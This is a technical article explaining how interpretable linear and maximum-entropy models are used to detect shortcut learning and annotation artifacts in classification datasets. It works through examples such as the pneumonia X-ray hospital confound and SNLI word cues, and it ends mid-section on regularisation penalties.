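# Using Interpretable Linear and Maximum-Entropy Models to Detect Shortcut Learning

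## Shortcuts, indicator features and the maximum-entropy model

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as documents or X-ray images into categories. A classifier learns its decision rule from examples that people have labelled, and any property that accompanies a label in those examples can become part of the rule, even if it is irrelevant to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Much later work builds on this definition.

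Researchers can look for shortcuts using statistical models older than deep learning. A researcher names some properties of the inputs, fits a linear or maximum-entropy model to only those properties, and measures how well it predicts the label. The fitted model is simple enough for the researcher to see which properties its predictions depend on most. Here, a "cue" is any such property that holds information about the label, legitimate or not.

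### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the X-rays, 34.2% from Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the NIH. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network trained on the pooled X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

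A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled films. That rule is useless within a single hospital, because every patient gets the same rank. The network also did much worse within each hospital, scoring 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films. The network evidently detected some signs of disease, but a good part of its pooled score came from distinguishing the two hospitals. Predicting that a patient probably has pneumonia because the film came from Mount Sinai is a shortcut by the definition.

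The researchers had followed normal practice by keeping the test films separate from the training films and letting no Mount Sinai or NIH patient appear in both. This guards against memorisation but not against shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues illustrate with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would solve this problem, since the moons are also smaller. These rules all look equally good as long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures. When they moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

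A recent formal definition puts the same idea into symbols. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits an input into a core part and a spurious part, and compares how each relates to the label $y$ in training and in deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ (training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ (deployment)}.$$

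The spurious part helps predict the label during training, even when the core part is already known, but no longer does so in deployment. In the pneumonia case, the core part is what the X-ray shows of the lungs, and the spurious part is anything that reveals the hospital. The formula takes this split as given, so whoever uses it must decide what belongs to the core and know something about deployment. Other authors define the split differently, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field has no single agreed formal definition.

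### Present, predictive, used

Three questions about a cue need separate answers: whether it occurs more often with one label than with the others, how well it predicts the label by itself, and whether a given neural model relies on it. The terminology in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates the first question from the third: a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on one.

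A feature can be strongly associated with a label without a model relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examines this in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs with the word as in pairs without it. The study edited ten such cues, one at a time, out of a sample of sentences while keeping the meaning relation intact, and checked whether the predictions of two language models changed. The older model, BERT, relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, which has the same general design but stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second,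 even though its odds ratio was 10.01.

The X-ray study covers all three questions. The gap between 34.2% and 1.2% shows that the cue is in the data, and the 0.861 shows how well the cue predicts on its own. To find out whether networks exploit it, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the institutions. When both institutions had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on films from those institutions and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on films from those institutions and 0.641 on films from Indiana. The Indiana collection contains only 39 films with pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way, but the gap of more than 0.25 in the unbalanced condition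 is far larger than that.

A named-cue baseline is a simple model over features that a person can name, fitted to measure what those cues alone can predict. A researcher can use it to check directly whether a cue is in the data and how well it predicts, but needs further tests on a neural network to find out whether the network relies on that cue.

### Indicator features

To put a cue into such a model one has to turn it into a number. The usual device is the indicator feature, a function $f(x, y)$ of an input $x$ and a candidate label $y$. It equals 1 when a stated property of the input holds and the label is a particular one, and 0 otherwise. "The film comes from Mount Sinai, and the label is pneumonia" is an indicator feature. Manning, in *Maxent Models and Discriminative Estimation*, a set of lecture slides, gives three for the task of deciding whether a word is a noun or a verb:

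- $f_1 = 1$ if the label is noun and the word is in lower case and ends in "d";
- $f_2 = 1$ if the label is noun and the word before it is "to", used as the infinitive marker;
- $f_3 = 1$ if the label is verb and the word is in lower case.

Each feature pairs a cue with a label, even though the cue is a property of the input alone, because the model has to compare labels. A feature that depended only on the input would add the same amount to every label's score, leaving the differences between them unchanged. O'Connor (2018), in *Log-linear models (part 1I)*, lists such features as invalid for this reason.

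### From averages to a model

*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) proposed assigning probabilities to labels by matching what the labelled examples show about the chosen indicator features and assuming as little as possible about everything else.

Their opening example has no context $x$. An expert translator renders the English word "in" as one of five French expressions: *dans*, *en*, *à*, *au cours de* or *pendant*. Someone who knows only this has no reason to prefer any of them and should give each a probability of 1/5. Now suppose the translator picks *dans* or *en* 30% of the time (figures from the example, as repeated in Holzmann's *Maximum Entropy and Language Processing*). The most even distribution that fits this fact gives those two 3/20 each and the other three 7/30 each. If the translator also picks *dans*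 or *à* half of the time, the answer is hard to guess because both facts involve *dans*. Finding it requires an exact definition of "most even" and a way to compute the distribution.

**The constraints.** Write $\tilde p(x, y)$ for the share of training examples that have input $x$ and label $y$, and $\tilde p(x)$ for the share that have input $x$. The model that we want is a conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$. For each feature $f_i$, Berger and colleagues require that its average under the model equal its average in the training data:

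$$\sum_{x,y} \tilde p(x)\, p(y \mid x)\, f_i(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{x,y} \tilde p(x,y)\, f_i(x,y).$$

If 17% of the training examples are pneumonia films from Mount Sinai, the model must assign 17% of its total probability over the training inputs to that combination. Usually, infinitely many distributions satisfy a given set of such constraints.

**The choice among them.** The measure of evenness is the conditional entropy,

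$$H(p) = -\sum_{x,y} \tilde p(x)\, p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x),$$

which is zero for a model with no uncertainty and largest, at the logarithm of the number of labels, for one that treats all labels alike. The maximum-entropy model is the distribution with the highest $H$ among those that meet the constraints. There is always exactly one.

**The exponential form.** To find it, attach a multiplier $\lambda_i$ to each constraint and maximise

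$$H(p) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big( p(f_i) - \tilde p(f_i) \big),$$

where $p(f_i)$ and $\tilde p(f_i)$ are the two averages from the constraint. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers. Set the derivative with respect to each $p(y \mid x)$ to zero, with the condition that the probabilities for each $x$ add up to 1. The result is that $\log p(y \mid x)$ equals $\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x,y)$ plus a term that does not depend on $y$. Hence

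$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x,y')\Big).$$

This form follows from the constraints and the requirement that the distribution be otherwise as even as possible, rather than being assumed at the start. The multipliers are the model's weights, one for each feature.

We can now handle the third fact about the translator. Let the constraint on *dans* and *en* have weight $\lambda_1$ and the constraint on *dans* and *à* have weight $\lambda_2$. *Dans* gets both weights, *en* and *à* get one each, and the other two expressions get none, so the probability of *dans* times that of *pendant* must equal the probability of *en* times that of *à*. Combining this with the constraints gives a quadratic equation, and the resulting probabilities are about 0.186 for *dans*, 0.114 for *en*, 0.314 for *à* and 0.193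 for each of the others. The weights are $\lambda_1 \approx -0.52$ and $\lambda_2 \approx 0.49$. With more features and with contexts, there is generally no such formula, so a computer has to search for the weights.

**Maximum likelihood.** What the computer maximises is a familiar quantity. Put the exponential form back into the expression with the multipliers, and what is left depends on the weights alone. The weights that satisfy the constraints are those that make it smallest, and so make its negative largest. That negative is

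$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, \tilde p(f_i) - \sum_x \tilde p(x) \log Z(x) \;=\; \sum_{x,y} \tilde p(x,y) \log p(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. So the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the averages is also the member of the exponential family that best fits the training labels. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\lambda_i$ confirms this, because it equals the training average of $f_i$ minus its model average, which is zero exactly when the constraint holds. The log-likelihood is concave, so a hill-climbing search ends at the global maximum.

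**Logistic regression.** Suppose there are two labels, 1 and 0, and that each property $\phi_i$ of the input is paired with both, with weights $\lambda_{i,1}$ and $\lambda_{i,0}$. Divide the top and bottom of the exponential form by the term for label 1, and it turns into

$$p(1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x)\big)}, \qquad w_i = \lambda_{i,1} - \lambda_{i,0}.$$

With two labels, the maximum-entropy model is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. With more than two, it is multinomial logistic regression. The University of Rochester's *CSC 446 Notes* treat the names as synonyms. In the two-label case, only the difference $w_i$ between a property's weights for the two labels affects the prediction. When the property goes from absent to present and everything else stays fixed, the log-odds of label 1 rise by $w_i$.

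### The noun and the verb by hand

Manning's slides attach weights to the three features from the noun-and-verb task: 1.2 for $f_1$, −1.8 for $f_2$ and 0.3 for $f_3$. Take the word "aid" in the phrase "to aid". It is in lower case, it ends in "d" and it follows "to", so both noun features are active if the label is noun, and the verb feature is active if the label is verb. The scores are

$$\text{noun: } 1.2 - 1.8 = -0.6, \qquad \text{verb: } 0.3.$$

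Exponentiation makes the scores positive: $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.549$ and $e^{0.3} \approx 1.350$. Their sum is 1.899, and dividing by it gives

$$p(\text{noun}) \approx 0.549 / 1.899 \approx 0.29, \qquad p(\text{verb}) \approx 1.350 / 1.899 \approx 0.71.$$

The ending raises the noun score, and the preceding "to" lowers it by more. Without $f_2$ the noun score would be 1.2, and the probability of a noun would rise to about 0.71. This explanation of the model's answer is exact, because each score is simply a sum of weights.

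### Accidents in the training data

Because of the constraints, the predicted count of every feature equals its actual count at the optimum, as Manning writes in the slides. A model without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) must therefore reproduce every feature-label count in the training data. This matters for the study of shortcuts because those counts can reflect who wrote the examples as well as the task itself.

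*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a dataset in which each item presents a claim, a reason and two candidate statements, and the task is to pick the candidate that links the reason to the claim. In 66% of the training items, exactly one candidate contains the word "not", and in 65% of those items that candidate is correct. A maximum-entropy model whose only feature is "the chosen candidate contains 'not' and the other does not" must match this training frequency, so it gives such candidates a probability of 0.65, which means a weight of $\log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. In the test items, however, the candidate with "not" is correct only 52% of the time, so the feature predicts the answer barely better than chance.

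The effect is extreme for rare features. Suppose a word occurs in four training documents and all four have the same label. The model must assign that label a probability of 1 in each of them, which no finite weight achieves. Manning gives the example of a coin that lands heads four times out of four, for which the best-fitting weight is infinite. A large weight can therefore come from four coincidences as easily as from a strong regularity. Researchers use regularisation to limit such weights, and they score the model on held-out examples.

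The counts have to match only in total, not in each case. O'Connor's slides illustrate this with the word "bank" after "the". The model can give "bank" a higher probability when "loan" has appeared earlier in the text, as long as the average over all occurrences of "the" agrees with the data. This lets the model combine overlapping cues, but it also means that a weight describes a cue given the other features, not on its own.

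### A measuring instrument

The output layer of a typical neural classifier has the same exponential form as a maximum-entropy model, but its inputs are unnamed numbers computed by earlier layers rather than properties that a person wrote down. The X-ray network had 6,963,081 parameters, none of which stood for "Mount Sinai". Zech and colleagues describe the available methods for finding out what drove its predictions as inexact. To learn whether the hospital could be identified from the films, they had to train another network, which recognised 99.95% of the NIH test films. They also discovered, by looking through images, that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its films with the colours inverted. In a model over indicator features, hospital and department would each have had a named feature with its own weight.

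Researchers use the simple model because they can interpret it. Its accuracy matters only as a measure of how well a shortcut can score on the benchmark. The hospital rule's score of 0.861 shows that a model can do well without looking at the lungs. The X-ray network scored higher, at 0.931, but that does not show that it avoided the shortcut.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a linear model in this way in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They predicted the outcomes of 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal from short case summaries. The summaries derive from judgments written after the judges had decided, so a phrase like "claimant failed to" may reveal the result. The best linear model, which used 5,000 three-word phrases as features, scored 62.27 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that averages performance over the three possible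 outcomes. They then had a language model pick out the phrases that seemed to disclose the outcome, and a logistic regression on those 200 phrases alone scored 56.07. Two legal experts who worked from the same summaries scored about 51.

The score of 56.07 from the 200 giveaway phrases alone is useful for interpreting the full model's 62.27, not for forecasting tribunal decisions. It does not measure how much the full model depends on those phrases. When Watson and colleagues deleted all 200 from the test texts, the full model's score fell only to 60.85, presumably because other wording carried much of the same information. The interpretation is also only as reliable as the list of phrases. In a blind check of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model on which ones were giveaways just 53% of the time.

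Berger and colleagues state explicitly that the maximum-entropy principle is a way to combine constraints and does not determine which constraints, and therefore which features, to include, although there are typically thousands or even millions of possible ones. If a cue is missing from the feature list and no listed feature acts as a proxy for it, it cannot be detected from the weights.

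## Naming the candidate cues and screening them one at a time

Before fitting a model, an auditor (anyone who checks a dataset for shortcuts) needs a list of cues. Most auditors choose templates, such as "the text contains the word *w*", and have a program fill each one with every value that occurs in the data. One template can yield tens of thousands of indicator features. The auditor then screens them by measuring how strongly each feature, on its own, is associated with a label.

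Much of the work on screening uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). The workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, so their writing habits could become cues to the label.

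### Templates, and what a positive result would mean

The most common template is the presence of a single word or two adjacent words. In SNLI, a positive result usually reflects a writer's habit. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are more common in entailments, modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" in neutral hypotheses, and negations in contradictions. "Sleeping" is also more common in contradictions, because a sleeping person is not doing the things that captions describe. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which showed workers a caption about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors."

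Text written by language models has the same problem, and it is often worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Two of the words that give away Llama 2's neutral hypotheses, "Someone" and "catch", appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. An auditor who finds a word like this should first check the instructions the writers received.

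Common function words such as "the", "to" and "you" are harder to judge. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) treat the share of such words in a text as a shortcut feature, but don't count negations. They concede that pronouns carry meaning, so the feature could be legitimate for some tasks, but argue that "I like this movie" and "You like this movie" are equally positive.

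Longer word sequences and character sequences pick up style. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, studied the Story Cloze task, in which a system reads four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. They used sequences of four characters and sequences of one to five words, replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the word sequences with their parts of speech to keep out the topic. A logistic regression that saw single endings without the story classified them as right or wrong with 61.2% accuracy (chance is 50%) from the word sequences, 63.9% from the character sequences and 64.5% from all the features together. Accuracy above chance here means that people write differently when asked for a wrong ending. Character sequences predict slightly better than word sequences but are harder to interpret, since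 the same four letters can belong to many different words.

Length takes only one feature to represent and can still be informative. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailments by deleting words from the caption, and neutral sentences by adding a detail such as a purpose. Punctuation can be used as a template in the same way. Zhu and colleagues count the punctuation marks and divide by the length of the text. In the Story Cloze data, an exclamation mark is a strong sign that the writer wrote the whole story rather than an ending to someone else's.

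That last cue reveals the source of a text, which an auditor can also enter directly as a tag. The Story Cloze training stories have only their original, correct endings. If a researcher used these as the correct examples and took the wrong endings from the writers hired to produce them, each label would have its own source. Schwartz and colleagues separated those two groups with 75.6% accuracy, compared with 64.5% when the same writers had produced both the right and the wrong endings. If a source tag predicts the label, the dataset combines collections with different label frequencies, as in the pneumonia data from two hospitals.

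Metadata fields require a second check, because a model normally sees only the text. A field that predicts the label is a practical danger only if the model can recover it from that input. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, added the identity of the person who wrote each example to the input of BERT. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). They then tested whether a model could identify the writer from the text alone. It identified the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, at most 1) of 0.8, but scored below 0.5 for the most productive MNLI writers. Geva and colleagues recommend putting different writers in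 the training and test sets.

Overlap is the only template on this list that compares two parts of the input. Zhu and colleagues divide the number of shared words by the length of each sentence. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of other hypotheses. Because the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis that uses only its premise's words is an entailment about 96% of the time. This association is partly legitimate, because deleting a detail from a true sentence usually leaves it true. But "the man bit the dog" uses the same words as "the dog bit the man" and doesn't follow from it. Overlap can also rise when other cues weaken. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports fewer give-away words under two collection methods that start from similar sentences, and warns that the high overlap in those data may be the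 reason.

How a feature is coded matters less than which template is chosen. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried three codings of words and word pairs on 19 benchmarks for language models: number of occurrences, presence, and a count that gives less weight to words found in many texts. Counts and presence performed almost identically, probably because most of the useful words occur only once in a prompt. The weighted count generally did worse, since it plays down the common words that may be most closely tied to the labels. Indicator features, which record only presence, therefore lose little in this kind of audit. On nine of the 19 benchmarks, a set of readability and vocabulary measures did best on the validation data, and an auditor who lists only words would not have tested those measures.

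### Frequency cut-offs and the training split

Most words in a large collection are rare, and a rare word can easily appear with only one label by chance. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs twice has a one-in-three chance of having the same label both times. For a word that occurs five times, the chance falls to 1 in 81. Researchers therefore set a minimum count. Schwartz and colleagues kept sequences that occur at least five times in the training set, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) lists only words with at least five occurrences, and Gururangan and colleagues dropped words with fewer than ten occurrences when they trained a classifier on MNLI. None of these thresholds comes from a theory. Even with a minimum of five, about 120 of every 10,000 words that occur exactly five times and are unrelated to the label would still appear with only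 one label.

The auditor should choose both the cut-off and the words using only the training data. If an auditor tests 28,000 words at a 1% significance level and none has a real connection to the label, about 280 will still pass by chance. If the screening included the test examples, those words will seem to predict the test labels too, and the test score will overstate how well the cues predict the label. Screening only the training examples avoids this because the chance associations will not carry over to the test examples, and the test score will show that.

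### Pointwise mutual information

The older screening measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used for SNLI and MNLI. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

The right-hand form shows that when the labels are equally common, ranking words by PMI for a label is the same as ranking them by the share of their uses that fall under it. The score doesn't depend on how many times a word is used, so a word that occurs only once gets the highest possible score for the label it appears under.

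Users of PMI avoid this problem in several ways. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before computing the scores, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Proebsting and Poliak instead kept words with at least 80% of their uses under one label and sorted them by frequency. In their portion of SNLI, the first contradiction word on the list is "sleeping" (84% of 1,747 uses), ahead of "Nobody" (93% of 592). Such lists are easy to read, but the cut-off is arbitrary and excludes common words that lean moderately towards one label.

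### The z-test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced these adjustments with one statistical test. Let $n$ be the number of times a word occurs, $\hat p$ the share of those uses under a given label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/2 for two balanced labels and 1/3 for three. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

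The denominator is the standard deviation that $\hat p$ would have by chance alone, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the share exceeds its expected value. Gardner and colleagues chose a significance level of 0.01 and divided it by the roughly 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary. This is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the probability of any false alarm across all the tests below 0.01. The resulting level for each word is about 0.00000036, which corresponds to $z \approx 4.96$. Counting each combination of word and label as a separate test would raise the threshold only to about 5.17.

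Four invented words show how the two measures differ, with three balanced labels and natural logarithms:

| Uses of the word | Share under one label | PMI | z | Above 4.96? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.59 | 1.8 | no |
| 900 | 40% | 0.18 | 4.2 | no |
| 1,800 | 40% | 0.18 | 6.0 | yes |
| 20,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 8.0 | yes |

For the word with 900 uses, the excess over 1/3 is 0.067 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/900} \approx 0.0157$, which gives $z \approx 4.2$. Doubling the number of uses multiplies $z$ by $\sqrt 2$ and takes the word over the threshold, but leaves its PMI unchanged. Smoothing by adding 100 to each word-label count would cut the PMI of the word with ten uses from 0.59 to 0.03 and give the two middle words scores of 0.14 and 0.16. Smoothing therefore takes some account of frequency, but it doesn't provide a justifiable threshold.

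Solving the formula for $\hat p$ gives the smallest share that counts as significant, which is 57% for a word with 100 uses, 36% for one with 10,000 and 34% for one with 100,000. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more deviations than PMI would suggest. The two words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the finding that workers made sentences neutral by adding a purpose. Neural models trained on such data shift their predictions in response to words with a high $z$.

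The test measures the evidence for a cue, not its usefulness. The word with 20,000 uses in the table has the highest $z$, but a classifier using only this word would be right 36% of the time when it occurs. How much a cue can contribute depends on how often it is right where it applies and how often it applies, which Niven and Kao report separately as its productivity and coverage. In the training items of their argument dataset, "not" has a coverage of 66% and a productivity of 65%. Coverage is 44% in the validation items and 77% in the test items, while productivity falls to 62% and then 52%. Following "not" wherever it applies and tossing a coin elsewhere would score about 60% on the training set, 55% on the validation set and just under 52% on the test set.

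A high $z$ does not guarantee that an association will hold in other data. In the same example, with 1,210 training items, "not" has a $z$ of about 8.5, far beyond chance, yet the association almost vanishes in the test items. The $z$ statistic concerns the process that produced the training data, and another split may have been produced differently. The formula also treats every use of a word as an independent observation. If one prolific writer has a favourite word, or a language model repeats a stock phrase thousands of times, the effective number of observations is smaller than $n$ and the evidence is weaker than $z$ implies.

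### Why more data does not remove the bias

As a dataset grows, accidental associations due to chance fade, but those due to how people write or select examples do not. Gardner and colleagues show this with a model based on rejection sampling.

Take two labels, and suppose that in an ideal collection a word appears equally often with each. A person draws an example from this collection. If it contains the word and has label 0, the person throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Of the word's uses, all those with label 1 survive, but only a fraction $1-r$ of those with label 0. The share with label 1 in the finished dataset is therefore

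$$p(1 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This share is 1/2 when $r = 0$ and rises to 1 as $r$ approaches 1. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only brings the observed share closer to this biased value. The expected $z$ is $\sqrt n \, r/(2-r)$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases for any $r$ above zero. At a threshold of 4.96, a rejection rate of 10% becomes detectable after about 8,900 uses of the word, and a rate of 2% after about 241,000. With three labels, the same reasoning gives a share of $1/(3-2r)$, so the word in the table with 40% of its uses under one label corresponds to a rejection rate of 25% under the other two.

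Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, not as a description of how people actually write. Under the model, the number of flagged words depends on the dataset's size as well as its quality. A random sample of about a quarter of SNLI contains far fewer flagged words than the full dataset, though the same process produced both. Audits that compare datasets should therefore use samples of equal size, as *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* did when it cut each collection to about 3,000 examples.

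Adding writers helps more than adding examples if the writers have different habits, because one person's preference for a word under one label can then cancel another's. More writers do not help with habits they all share, such as those that come from following the same instructions or from social stereotypes.

### Is every informative word a shortcut?

Gardner and colleagues argue that language-understanding tasks should be treated as what they call competency problems, in which no single feature, on its own, gives any information about the label. Every word that the z-test flags would then be a spurious cue. They reason that context can reverse the contribution of any word, through negation, sarcasm or metaphor, so someone who understands the language never judges by one word alone. The z-test can also be used without accepting this argument.

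Whether a predictive word counts as a spurious cue depends on the goal. The word "amazing" in a film review really does suggest that the reviewer liked the film, and Gardner and colleagues write that relying on it is useful if the goal is to sort reviews accurately. If the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, they write, researchers have to control for the word, because a system could score well by spotting it and ignoring the rest of the sentence. This reasoning applies only to benchmarks meant to measure understanding, so a company that filters customer complaints has no reason to regard "broken" as a spurious cue.

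Gardner and colleagues also applied the test to deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun in "ate spaghetti with forks". When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, and this combination stands out clearly in the results. Gardner and colleagues say that this is not an artefact, since "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English. A rule of grammar can produce the same statistical pattern as a writer's habit.

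Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviews with three parts: a subject ("the pizza"), a linking verb that may be negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious"). Reviewers in this example like pizza and dislike sushi, so "pizza" predicts a positive label, as does "delicious". But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a review's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to the subject, meaning that changing the subject alone would not change the label. A system that relies on "pizza" will fail among reviewers with other tastes, while one that relies on "delicious" will fail only where the word is often negated or has changed its meaning.

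The example also shows how rare a true competency problem would be. Suppose that reviewers use a negated verb in 10% of positive and 10% of negative reviews. The verb then gives no information about the label, but a favourable adjective appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. For both the verb and the adjective to be uninformative, exactly half of the reviews under each label would have to contain a negation. No natural collection of text looks like this, and a richer grammar would add more such conditions. Even in the balanced case, changing the verb or the adjective would reverse the sentiment, so a word can matter to the label even when the test doesn't detect it.

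Eisenstein concludes that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. The flagged words that deserve attention are those to which the label should be invariant, and identifying them requires knowledge of the task. He admits that invariance cannot distinguish "wasn't" from "delicious", since the label depends on both, although many researchers would object to a model that treats negation by itself as a sign of a bad review. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features, on which the label partly depends, are more common in language tasks, and that neither uniform shares nor invariance is the right requirement for them.

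In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) criticise the proposal by considering what would happen if dataset builders acted on it. Their toy training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so every $z$ is zero. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and misread "not very good". Builders would have to balance pairs as well, then triples, and a model could learn nothing from a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky also question the goal itself, because readers constantly rely on defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model without them would understand less.

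They grant that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where one does want to keep the model from learning the default. Gardner and colleagues have some evidence on the first point. An earlier method had picked out "ambiguous" SNLI examples that made better training data than the full set, and these examples contained far fewer flagged words than a random sample of the same size. Single-word associations and poor generalisation therefore seem to go together, at least in SNLI, even if removing every association is neither possible nor desirable.

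The dispute affects how an auditor reads the list more than how they produce it. Someone testing a benchmark of language understanding may treat each flagged word as a defect. In most other audits, the flagged words are only candidates, and "amazing" and "pizza" can both be on the list with similar scores.

### Single scores do not add up

Screening cues one at a time also misses how they work in combination, and no threshold can fix this. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that Gardner and colleagues test features only individually, whereas a model can combine many. Several weak cues may be strong together, and some of the strong cues may be redundant.

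Berger and Printz, in *A Comparison of Criteria for Maximum Entropy / Minimum Divergence Feature Selection*, measured the second effect. They wanted to improve a model that predicts the next word from the two words before it. Their candidate features were pairs of words in which the first makes the second more likely, such as "stocks" and "rose". For each candidate they computed the gain, which is the increase in average log-likelihood from adding only that feature to the existing model, with its best weight. Unlike a raw count or mutual information, the gain excludes information the model already captures.

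They then chose 10,000 features by each criterion and fitted the combined models. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among, fell from about 26.8 to 25.9 with the most frequent features, to 24.2 with those highest in mutual information, and to 22.8 with those highest in gain. But when features overlapped, their individual gains overstated their joint effect. For 10,000 pairs that could be any distance apart in a sentence, the individual gains summed to 0.45 bits per word, but the fitted model achieved only 0.13. For pairs that also had to be grammatically linked, which are seldom active at the same place, the sum was 0.20 and the fitted model achieved 0.17.

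## Fitting a sparse model and reading its weights

An auditor can account for overlap between cues by fitting all the candidates in one model, because each weight then depends on the other cues in the model. These weights are harder to interpret than separate scores, because a cue that predicts the label well can get a weight near zero, and a property unrelated to the label can get a large one.

### The two penalties

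To keep the model from reproducing every accident in the training counts, the auditor subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood $L(w)$, here summed over all training examples, and maximises the difference:

$$\text{L1: } \; L(w) - c\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } \; L(w) - c\sum_i w_i^2$$

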